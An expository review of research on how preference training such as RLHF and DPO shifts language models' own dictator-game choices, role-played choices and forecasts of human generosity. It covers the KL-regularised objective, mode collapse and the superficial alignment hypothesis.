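# Whether preference training changes a model's own choices, its simulations of other people, or both

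## The question and the three kinds of answer a model can give

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. To turn one into a chat assistant, developers first train the network to predict text from a huge corpus, most of it written by people. This stage is called pretraining. In the second stage, post-training, they adjust the network until it follows instructions and gives answers that people approve of. It is uncontroversial that post-training changes what a model answers when a user asks it to decide something for itself, but researchers disagree about whether it also changes how the model role-plays other people and what it predicts they will do.

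Selfishness is a convenient trait to study because developers train assistants to be considerate, and many people are less considerate than that. Economists have also run hundreds of small experiments with money that measure how selfish people are.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is what pretraining produces. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes it as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, whether or not the predicted text is kind. Much of what improves predictions of human writing is information about people, including how they behave when their interests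 conflict. In *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 finishes a story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. In the model's continuation, he writes her a lukewarm reference.

The standard recipe for post-training goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to a set of prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings.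 Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make outputs with a high predicted ranking more probable. The ranking and reinforcement steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training. RLHF rewards an accurate description of human behaviour only to the extent that the judges like it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of the contractors and researchers, not to any broader notion of human values.

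Current pipelines have more stages and far more data than InstructGPT's, which used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations and 33,000 for rankings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the pipeline behind the Instruct version of OLMo 3, an open model family. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on about 260,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse answer. Another AI model judged some of these pairs. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Here, a "tuned model" means one that has gone through any of these kinds of post-training.

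The examples in post-training are mostly dialogues between a user and an assistant, and the training adjusts the assistant's side. This produces a character, the assistant persona, which speaks whenever nobody has assigned the model another role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three tuned models to act out 275 roles and recorded the networks' internal activity, to locate this character among the others a model can play. The activity varied most along a line from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as consultant and reviewer, and the default assistant was near the consultant end. One of the three models, Gemma 2 27B, has a public base version, in which they found nearly the same dimensions of variation. So post-training seems to have picked out a region in a space of characters that pretraining had already built. It holds the model there only loosely,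 since emotional conversations or questions about the model's own nature could make the model drift away.

### The dictator game

In the dictator game, one participant, the "dictator", receives a sum of money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a second participant, who has no say. In most games, a player's choice depends on both what they want and what they expect the other player to do. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, chose the dictator game because the dictator has no response to anticipate.

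In a dictator game, someone who cared only about money would keep all of it. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled 616 treatments from 131 papers and found mean giving of 28%. *Altruism by age and social proximity* (Long and Krause, 2017) found almost the same figure, 27.7%, in a representative sample of Americans who divided ten imaginary lottery tickets between themselves and another person. This is mildly reassuring for work on language models, which also uses imaginary money, although the survey's recipients ranged from close family to strangers and respondents gave more to family.

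Capraro and colleagues gathered 94 experiments with the standard dictator game and had the full distribution of gifts for 41 of them. In those 41, 34.7% of dictators gave nothing, 25.9% gave half and 8.5% gave everything. A model that answered "$3 out of $10" every time would come close to the human average but would not reproduce this variation.

The 28% figure applies to the plain game, and giving changes with the wording and the options. In an all-or-nothing version, the share of altruistic choices went from 5% to 29% depending on whether the instructions spoke of "boosting" the other person or "stealing" from them. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's results in 2014 and confirmed all but one. They found that giving falls when the dictator may also take money from the recipient, an effect Engel had reported as insignificant. A model's answer should therefore be compared with the answers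 of people who faced the same wording.

### One game as three prompts

A researcher can put the same ten dollars to a model in three ways.

- Own choice: "You have ten $1 bills. Another person, who will never learn who you are, has none. How many of your bills do you give to that person?"
- Role-played choice: "You are a 41-year-old bus driver from Ohio, taking part in an experiment. You have ten $1 bills. Another person, who will never learn who you are, has none. How many of your bills do you give to that person?"
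- Forecast of others: "Imagine 1,000 people living in the USA. Each has ten $1 bills and is facing another person who has none and will never learn who they are. How many of the 1,000 give nothing, how many give $1, and so on up to $10?"

The forecast's wording follows Capraro and colleagues, who pasted in the instructions of a real experiment and then asked a model about 1,000 inhabitants of the country where it took place. The sentence about the bus driver is a persona prompt, an instruction that gives the model a character, a motive or a demographic profile. Role-played choices and forecasts both count as simulation of other people.

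A person's own choices, the roles they play and their predictions about others often differ. A generous person can play a miser on stage, and can predict that a third of strangers will keep all the money in a dictator game. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, insist on the same separation for models, because playing a game well and predicting how people play it are different skills. The money-maximising move in the dictator game is to give nothing, but a forecaster who expected that from every dictator would be wrong about two-thirds of them.

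With a base model, however, it is hard to say what an own choice would be, because the own-choice prompt is only more text to continue. The continuation might be another question from the same questionnaire. If the text resembles the record of an experiment, the continuation will be whatever some participant plausibly did next. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) builds on this property. Its dataset consists of transcripts of whole experimental sessions, addressed to the participant as "you", and it scores a model by the probability the model gives to the participant's real responses. If an ideal base model continued a dictator game in this format a hundred times, it would keep all the money in about 35 continuations and split it evenly in about 26. Each continuation simulates a participant, and there is no more reason to treat one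 of them as the model's own choice than any other.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model that has "thought of an object" has not actually chosen one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A base model likewise does not settle on one speaker, so they write that it has no "true authentic voice".

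After post-training, "you" in the own-choice prompt refers to the assistant persona, so repeated runs should show one character's policy instead of the many characters a base model produces. The same persona also interferes with the role-play and forecast prompts. When Lu and colleagues told tuned models to be a lawyer or a debugger, the models typically took on the job but still identified themselves as an AI. The amount a simulated bus driver gives may therefore be the amount the assistant would give. The assistant also makes the forecasts, and if it was trained to be tactful, it may describe people too favorably.

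### Three candidate answers

According to the *assistant-only* answer, training changes the model's own choices but not its simulations of other people. The assistant is one more character, and the model generates the others as before. The standard post-training procedure supports this answer. As Nguyen (2026) points out in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, it computes its training signal only on the assistant's words, so nothing in it directly teaches the model what other people are like.

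The *simulation* answer is that training also changes how the model represents other people. Shapira and colleagues propose that this could take the form of a normative bias, in which a model trained towards responses that people endorse comes to predict endorsed behaviour instead of actual behaviour. The assistant's preferences can also show up when someone else is speaking. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user says that a fair coin flip will decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it disprefers. They cut the message off just before the user reports the result, and the model predicted the next word. In one such message, heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. The tuned model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants, the base model stayed around 50%.

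Nguyen repeated the test on thirteen pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The base models stayed near an even split. Most tuned models leaned towards the harmless task, but by very different amounts. The harmless side of the coin got about 83% in Qwen 2.5 14B and about 54% in Llama 3.1 8B, and one small Gemma model leaned slightly the other way. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, where every training stage is public, the lean was absent after supervised fine-tuning and appeared with DPO. A sister model, whose DPO data ranked responses by the quality of their reasoning instead of the assistant's conduct, did not develop the lean.

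This is good evidence against the strictest assistant-only view. It is weaker evidence about generosity, because the predicted speaker is a user talking to the assistant about the assistant's next task, while a bus driver in Ohio dividing ten dollars is a third party. Nguyen leaves open whether the tilt would persist if the coin and the tasks concerned third parties.

The last answer, *expression*, is that training changes the model's output in every role, including its forecasts, but leaves its internal information about people (its world model) unchanged. The idea descends from the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of 2023, that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and post-training mostly teaches it a format and a style. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared the information inside six base models and their tuned versions with the answers they gave. The models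 had to classify German texts as written by a human or an AI. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training instead brought the answers of several models into line with what the probes could already read.

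Laubrock's results show that a gap between knowledge and answer can exist and that post-training can widen or close it. They don't show that such a gap exists in the dictator game, because neither task involves money or other people's motives. They also make it harder to blame preference training. In the two models with public intermediate stages, performance on the authorship task began to worsen during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

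The table sets out what each answer predicts for the dictator game, assuming that training pushes towards generosity.

| | Own choice | Role-played choice | Forecast of others | Information about real giving inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, on any of the answers | No fixed chooser; a spread like that of human participants | A spread like that of people who fit the description | Close to the human spread | Present |
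| Tuned model, assistant-only | More generous | As in the base model | As in the base model | Unchanged |
| Tuned model, simulation | More generous | More generous | Too generous | Distorted |
| Tuned model, expression | More generous | More generous | Too generous | Unchanged, though the answers do not show it |

The base row is an idealisation, since a small or badly prompted base model may forecast poorly for reasons unrelated to generosity. The two bottom rows are identical on all three outputs, so asking a tuned model more questions of the same sort cannot distinguish them. A researcher has to look inside the network or extract a prediction in a way that bypasses the assistant's manner of speaking. Nguyen's coin flips present the same difficulty, because they are consistent with both an assistant that biases an otherwise neutral predictor and a predictor that has itself acquired preferences.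 A model might also play a convincing miser on request but still forecast most people to give generously, a mixed result that fits none of the rows.

### Who needs to know

Social scientists increasingly use language models in place of human participants, to pilot an experiment or to guess how a population will respond to a new policy. Binz and colleagues list simulated patients for training psychiatrists and simulated pupils for designing lessons among the hoped-for uses. Most such studies use tuned models because they are easy to get and prompt, but Binz and colleagues find that post-training makes models fit human responses less well. The assistant-only answer would cause these users the least trouble, because the assistant's generosity would not matter once they gave the model a role or asked it for a forecast.

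The other case is advice, which is probably more common by now. A charity that asks a chatbot how much donors will give is asking for a forecast, whether or not anyone involved thinks of it as a simulation. Capraro and colleagues found that GPT-4 overestimated giving, and named RLHF as one possible cause. They warn that such errors could lead fundraising campaigns to miss their targets. Predicting that people are more selfish than they are would also do harm, since many people cooperate only if they expect others to.

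If training has changed only how the model expresses its information about people, rewording the question could recover a sound forecast from the same model. If training has distorted the information itself, rewording will not bring it back, and the charity needs a base model or one trained further on human data. Binz and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model, Centaur, on records of psychological experiments improved its predictions of human responses, even on tasks it had not seen in training.

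## How preference training moves a model's word probabilities

Preference training makes some answers more probable and others less, and for the standard training objective a formula gives the size of the change. The formula applies only to prompts whose answers are rewarded in training. Most of these prompts are requests to an assistant, so the formula predicts how training changes a model's own choices, but not how it changes the model's role-played choices or its forecasts of other people.

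### The objective and its solution

If the reward model's score were all that counted in RLHF, training would soon exploit that model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set it out, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

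- x is a prompt and y is a complete answer to it.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x.
- π₀(y | x) is the same probability in the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
- r(x, y) is the reward, and E[…] is its average over the training prompts and the answers the model generates.
- KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart.
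- β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away.

Developers usually fit the reward with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives it a natural scale by assuming that judges prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. Judges therefore prefer an answer that scores one unit higher than another in about 73% of comparisons.

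The objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, takes as its starting point:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). π* maximizes the objective because, for a single prompt, the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*.

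Suppose a base model keeps the ten dollars with probability 0.6 and shares it with probability 0.4, and sharing earns one more unit of reward. At β = 1, the weight on sharing is multiplied by e and becomes 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09, while the weight on keeping stays at 0.6, so the tuned model shares with probability 1.09 / 1.69 ≈ 0.64. Halving β has the same effect as doubling the reward gap. At β = 0.5, the weight on sharing is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39, and the probability of sharing rises to 0.83.

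The next table applies the formula to three starting points, with sharing always worth one unit more than keeping.

| Probability of sharing before tuning | After tuning, β = 1 | After tuning, β = 0.5 | After tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.28 | above 0.999 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | above 0.999 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

In the middle row, the base model gives the sharing answer in 40% of its continuations, and judges prefer that answer 73% of the time. The tuned model gives it 64% or 83% of the time, depending on a setting the developer picked. Neither of the tuned model's figures is an estimate of how many people would share.

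The example simplifies two things. The reference model is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model, so π₀ already includes any changes from that stage. Training also moves the model toward π* but may not reach it, since developers often stop early. DPO has the same optimum and needs no separate reward model, but in practice it can lower the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers, which moves probability to answers outside the pair. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces this to the part of each update that lowers the rejected answer's probability.

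### Why the answers narrow

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without the penalty, the optimal model always gives the highest-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues imagine two answers, with judges preferring the first 51% of the time. Training for reward alone would produce a model that always gives the first. The penalty weakens this effect, and a larger β weakens it more. A 51–49 split corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.04. If the original model is equally likely to give either answer, the optimal model gives the first 51% of the time at β = 1, but 98% at β = 0.01.

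Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, where a mode is a peak in a probability distribution. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it happens when the optimisation works correctly. According to the formula, the ratio between two answers' target probabilities is their ratio in the reference model times exp(reward gap/β). Small differences in reward therefore have an exponential effect on the ratio, and at β = 0.001 the target puts nearly all the probability on one answer. If two answers earn the same reward, their ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β, so a good answer that was rare before training stays rare.

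GX-Chen and colleagues also show that the collapse can be avoided. They raise the reward of good answers that have a low reference probability by just enough to make up for that low probability. With this change, language models and models that design molecules produced more varied answers that were at least as good.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected reward itself and treats the KL penalty as a limit on it that developers have to tune carefully. Xiao and colleagues instead blame the penalty, because it carries over any imbalance in the reference model. In the worked example at β = 1, a model that started with even odds would end up sharing 73% of the time, as often as judges prefer sharing. Starting at 60–40 against sharing, it reaches only 64%. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call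 preference collapse, the reference model assigns an answer almost no probability, so the tuned model hardly ever produces it, however many judges prefer it.

Xiao and colleagues measured how common such extreme cases are by sampling two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities, using Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative probability for one of the two was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is almost always far less probable than a short one. Length would hardly matter for a one-word reply in the dictator game, since "$0" and "$5" are equally long.

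Xiao and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with a term that favours variety, chosen so that the optimal model reproduces the judges' split. Their measure of the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, with some loss of fluency. This change makes a model fairer to a minority of judges but no better at predicting how people behave. In the example, a model that matched the judges exactly would still share 73% of the time, however many people actually share.

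Shapira and colleagues cite GX-Chen and colleagues to explain why tuned models predict people less well in repeated games, but they overstate the claim. They write that the standard objective can only specify targets with a single peak, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues say this only of common settings, such as a weak penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero at the optimum. An answer with probability 0.0001 will probably not turn up in a hundred sampled replies, so the proof matters more to someone who reads the probabilities directly. On a rewarded prompt, anyone who knew the reward and β could recover the base model's spread from the ideal tilt by dividing out the factor exp(reward/β), which would turn 0.83 back into the original 0.40.

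Narrowing affects the three outputs differently. A collapsed model asked a hundred times for its own choice gives nearly the same amount each time, and a hundred simulated bus drivers may also all give the same amount. A written forecast, however, contains a whole distribution in one answer, so a model that always replies "35% give nothing, 26% give half" has collapsed completely and is still right about people. Its forecasts become too generous only if training favours generous forecasts, or if favouring generous choices on other prompts also changes the forecasts.

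### Prompts that training never rewarded

In the formula, the probabilities for one prompt don't depend on the rewards for another. If a model were a lookup table with one row per prompt, training would change only the rows for the rewarded prompts. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes the assistant share more can also change what the bus driver does.

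Ren and Sutherland derived an approximate equation for this spillover in 2024. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to turn down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After one small training step on prompt x with answer y, the log-probabilities at a different prompt x′ change by roughly

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

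Here, η is the learning rate. G(x, y) contains the errors on the training example, and so determines which words the update makes more or less probable there. K(x′, x) measures how strongly the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is close to zero, training on x barely changes the model's predictions for x′. A(x′) converts the resulting changes in the network's raw scores into changes in log-probability. The equation covers only one token. The over-refusal work applies it to the first token of a reply, on the grounds that this token largely decides whether a model refuses.

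The own-choice prompt and the bus-driver prompt from the previous section share most of their text, so K may well be large for that pair. The forecast prompt describes the same game, but the answer is eleven counts that add up to 1,000. Raising the probability of a particular gift has no obvious equivalent in that format, so K may be smaller. These are guesses until someone measures K in a real network on these prompts.

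Suppose that a persona prompt for a miser lowers the base model's probability of sharing to 0.05, and that the assistant's reward tilt spills over to him in full. According to the table of tuned probabilities, he would then share 28% of the time at β = 0.5 and nearly always at β = 0.1. Spillover could also go the other way, because post-training data contain some requests for role-play, and judges who want a convincing miser will reward answers in which he keeps the money.

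There is evidence that training a model on one task disturbs others, and that the disturbance grows as the model moves further from its starting point. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much performance a model loses on old tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the R² of this relation at 0.96, which would leave little for other factors to explain. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27) across models, methods and datasets. Neither group can explain why the two are related. Both measured lost test scores, which don't show whether a model shifted in a particular direction, such as toward prosocial answers. Nguyen's coin-flip result is more relevant because DPO on the assistant's replies changed the words that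 the model predicted for the user.

### The case that only style changes

Two papers from 2023 suggested that post-training changes little except how a model speaks. *LIMA* (2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment only teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If the model already has the knowledge from pretraining, a small number of examples should be enough. To test this, *LIMA* fine-tuned the base model LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with answers in the style of a helpful assistant, taken from question-and-answer forums or written by hand. According to the summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), human judges found the resulting model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The model was fine-tuned only to imitate example answers and had no preference training.

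Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models token by token. Their method has four steps:

1. Give a question to the tuned model and let it write a full reply, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. At each position in the reply, give the base model the question and the reply up to that point.
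3. Rank all possible next tokens by the base model's probabilities and find the rank of the token that the tuned model chose.
4. Call the position "unshifted" if the rank is 1, "marginal" if it is 2 or 3, and "shifted" if it is lower.

Lin and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,000 examples with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. On average, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. Across three pairs of models of that size, they found that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted. In two of those pairs, the tuned model had only supervised fine-tuning.

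Many of the shifted tokens were words that give a reply its tone or structure, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Here". Others belonged to refusals and warnings, like "sorry", "cannot" and the beginning of "apologize". In a reply about a dog breed, the base model's predictions matched on the word "Chihuahua" and on the animal's weight and length. Differences were largest at the start of a reply and shrank as it went on. A base model given the opening "Thank you for asking! The" could continue with a fluent answer.

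Lin and colleagues concluded that a good prompt might achieve the same results as tuning. Without such a prompt, base models tend to repeat the question or invent new ones. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three fixed examples of polite, well-organised replies. On a test set of 1,000 instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had supervised fine-tuning, and Llama-2-70B-chat, which also had RLHF.

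If this were all that training did, the assistant-only answer would seem very plausible. The model would have learned to greet, apologise and make lists, and little of that would carry over to its simulation of the bus driver.

### One token can be the whole choice

The percentages don't support that conclusion. Suppose a tuned model answers the own-choice prompt in 100 words, or about 130 tokens, with a greeting, an amount, some reasons and an offer to discuss further. If the amount is $5 where the base model would have put $0, the model's entire choice is in a single token, which makes up less than 1% of the reply.

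The token-shift method might not count this token as shifted. In the experiments that Capraro and colleagues collected, people most often gave nothing and next most often gave half. A base model that reproduced those frequencies would rank $5 second, so the position would be marginal and fall within the 92.2%. So would the position in the worked example, where sharing rises from 0.40 to 0.83 and moves from second place to first. If the base model already gave $5 a probability of 55% and the tuned model gave it 99%, the position would be unshifted, even though nearly all the variation had gone.

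The method also hides how a choice affects the rest of the reply, because the base model always predicts the next token from what the tuned model has written so far. Once "$5" is in the text, either model is likely to continue with a remark about fairness, so all those later tokens count as agreement.

Averages of KL divergence have a similar weakness. Moving the probability of sharing from 0.40 to 0.83 reverses the model's more likely choice but adds only about 0.39 to the divergence. If a base model opens a reply with "Thank" 1% of the time and the tuned model always does, that opening adds 4.6, nearly twelve times as much.

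Work on mathematics confirms that a few tokens can matter a great deal. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a customer buys pastries that total $694. A partly tuned model sets out the problem neatly and gets the subtotals right, but then writes $894. The fully tuned model writes a 6 where the base model would have written an 8, and gets the right answer.

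*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In one version, SimpleRL, the probabilities at more than 98% of token positions had barely changed. The team then had the base model solve problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but took the next token from the tuned model wherever the two differed strongly. Replacing an average of 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the tuned model. Inserting 29 tokens from the base model into the tuned model's solutions was enough to lower its accuracy to the base model's level.

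Even at the positions that had changed a lot, the tuned model's most probable token was among the base model's top three in more than 90% of cases. So Lin and colleagues' categories would show almost perfect agreement between a model that solves 8% of these problems and one that solves 25%. The important tokens also can't be picked out by eye, because they included many ordinary function words, and a human reader would often have considered the base model's alternative just as good. These experiments rewarded correct answers, not approval, so they show how much a token count can miss but don't settle what preference training does to generosity.

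Another problem with applying the token-shift results to simulations of other people is that the measurements come from the assistant's replies. Two models may give the same weight for a Chihuahua and still differ in how much money they predict a bus driver would keep. The method would be easy to adapt, since a researcher could have the tuned model reply in a role, or write a forecast, and compare the two models' full probabilities for the amounts alone.

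### Later tests and the defenders' reply

Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the superficial part of tuning. They froze the layers of a Llama-2 base model that process the text and trained only the final layer, a linear map that converts the network's internal state into scores for the next token, to copy the chat version's output. They reasoned that any resulting improvement could not come from a better understanding of the text.

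The adjusted layer recovered an average of 58% of the chat version's gains on school mathematics and 78% of its gains on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. It recovered all of the gains in safety, measured by replies to harmful requests and by toxic language. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial, and that reasoning is the main exception.

The safety result is the most relevant one here, because whether to help with a harmful request is a choice. Adjusting only the last layer changed that choice completely. "Superficial" in this sense describes where a change sits in the network, so a superficial change can still turn a selfish assistant into a generous one. In the same study, fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on LIMA's data taught it to sound like a helpful assistant but not to refuse harmful requests. Its rate of unsafe replies rose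 from 0.66 in the base model to 0.84, while the chat version's rate was zero.

Other work has found that reasoning training changes more than style. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the token-shift method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that writes out long chains of thought, and compared it with much smaller Qwen models. Disagreement between an ordinary tuned model and its base model fell as the reply went on and stayed low. Disagreement between the reasoning model and a model without such training fell to about 20% of tokens, then rose again to around 30%. The difference in size is probably not the cause, since a small model with reasoning training agreed closely with the large one throughout. The reasoning and non-reasoning models disagreed mostly on the words "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively". In a chain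 of thought, "wait" can mark the point at which a model reconsiders its answer, so these differences may not be only stylistic.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, separated the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a small base model, OLMo-2-1B, on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, some of which they had corrupted. After training on correct solutions, the model solved 43.6% of the test problems, given two attempts at each. After training only on corrupted solutions, it solved 13.8% on average. Reinforcement learning then brought all versions to about 60%. A version first fine-tuned on eight three-line sums, all of them wrong, reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35% for a version with no supervised stage. Misra, Vinod and Dai infer that the supervised stage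 teaches form and the reinforcement stage teaches reasoning.

That result limits how far LIMA's findings generalise, since LIMA's model had only a supervised stage. But the result comes from one very small model and one kind of problem, and reinforcement learning may still have been drawing on abilities from pretraining. In the Qwen team's comparison of the two stages, supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning may therefore have larger effects while changing fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning, which teaches form.

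Defenders of the hypothesis can accept nearly all of this. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that critics and supporters have been using "knowledge" in different senses, and they replace the word with a measurable quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

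The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or extra weights it contains, but not the model or standard software libraries. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

The length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given score can't be computed exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs and treated the best ones as upper limits. A program of 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, raised the base version of OLMo 3 32B from below 30% to 72.2% on school mathematics. Another, of 3,992 bits, raised the 7B version's English–French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4. Critics including Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024 had objected that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the length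 depends on the target score. A 151-kilobyte program got the 32B model to 78.4%, and going much higher might take far more. They also reply to Chen and colleagues that there is no reason to count only changes to the last layer as superficial.

This is also the best answer to the objection about the dictator game. Specifying one of the eleven amounts from $0 to $10 takes less than four bits. If the base model already gives $5 a quarter of the time, training has to add very little information to make $5 the usual answer. The hypothesis is about what a model knows, so it is compatible with a large change in what the model chooses. A defender can add that the model can still simulate selfish dictators, and that a short prompt should be enough to make it do so.

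That last step needs its own evidence, because a short program that works with base weights shows that the base model has the information, but post-training could make it harder to reach. For mathematics, post-training had the opposite effect. The pretrained OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score, while the tuned version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. But the tuned model's training data had included that benchmark, and no stage of its training rewarded accurate predictions of how selfish people are. The corresponding test would compare the shortest program that gets an accurate dictator-game forecast from the base weights with the shortest one that gets it from the tuned weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not run this test, and the more direct evidence on whether the information survives comes from the network's internal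 activity.

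## What tuned models choose when they answer as themselves

Preference training should make a model's own choices more generous and less varied. Experiments that give a tuned model imaginary money and no role to play often find both effects. But some models keep almost everything, and a model that shares generously in one experiment may share almost nothing in another with different wording.

### Dictator games

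Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, asked eight tuned models to divide $10 with another participant. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times. They also varied the sum, the currency and the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction placed before a conversation. Most models typically gave half, whereas people give 28% on average. When models departed from an even split, they tended to give more than half, and Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. The exception was a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which favoured itself more often than the others.

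Details that should not matter sometimes had large effects. Gemini gave far more when the unit was written "BTC" than when it was written "Bitcoin". It also gave away a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people give a smaller share. Several other companies' models became more generous when given the long system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot.

Tuned models' choices also vary less than people's. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), GPT-4o split the money equally in 99% of dictator game trials, whereas only about a quarter of human dictators do.

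Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, tried to work out what such choices maximise. They had five chatbots play six kinds of game, 50 times each, and compared the choices with this family of utility functions:

U = [b · (own payoff)ʳ + (1 − b) · (partner's payoff)ʳ]^(1/r)

Here, b is the weight on the player's own payoff, so b = 1 describes a selfish player and b = 0 a selfless one. The exponent r determines whether the player also dislikes unequal payoffs. The best-fitting b was 0.5 for the chatbots and 0.6 for human players.

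At r = 1 and b = 0.5, U is half the total payoff, so the player tries to maximize the two players' combined earnings. This goal fits the chatbots' choices in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The chatbots cooperated in 60% to 100% of runs, compared with 45% for people. The goal doesn't explain their choices in the dictator game, where the total is the same however the dictator divides it.

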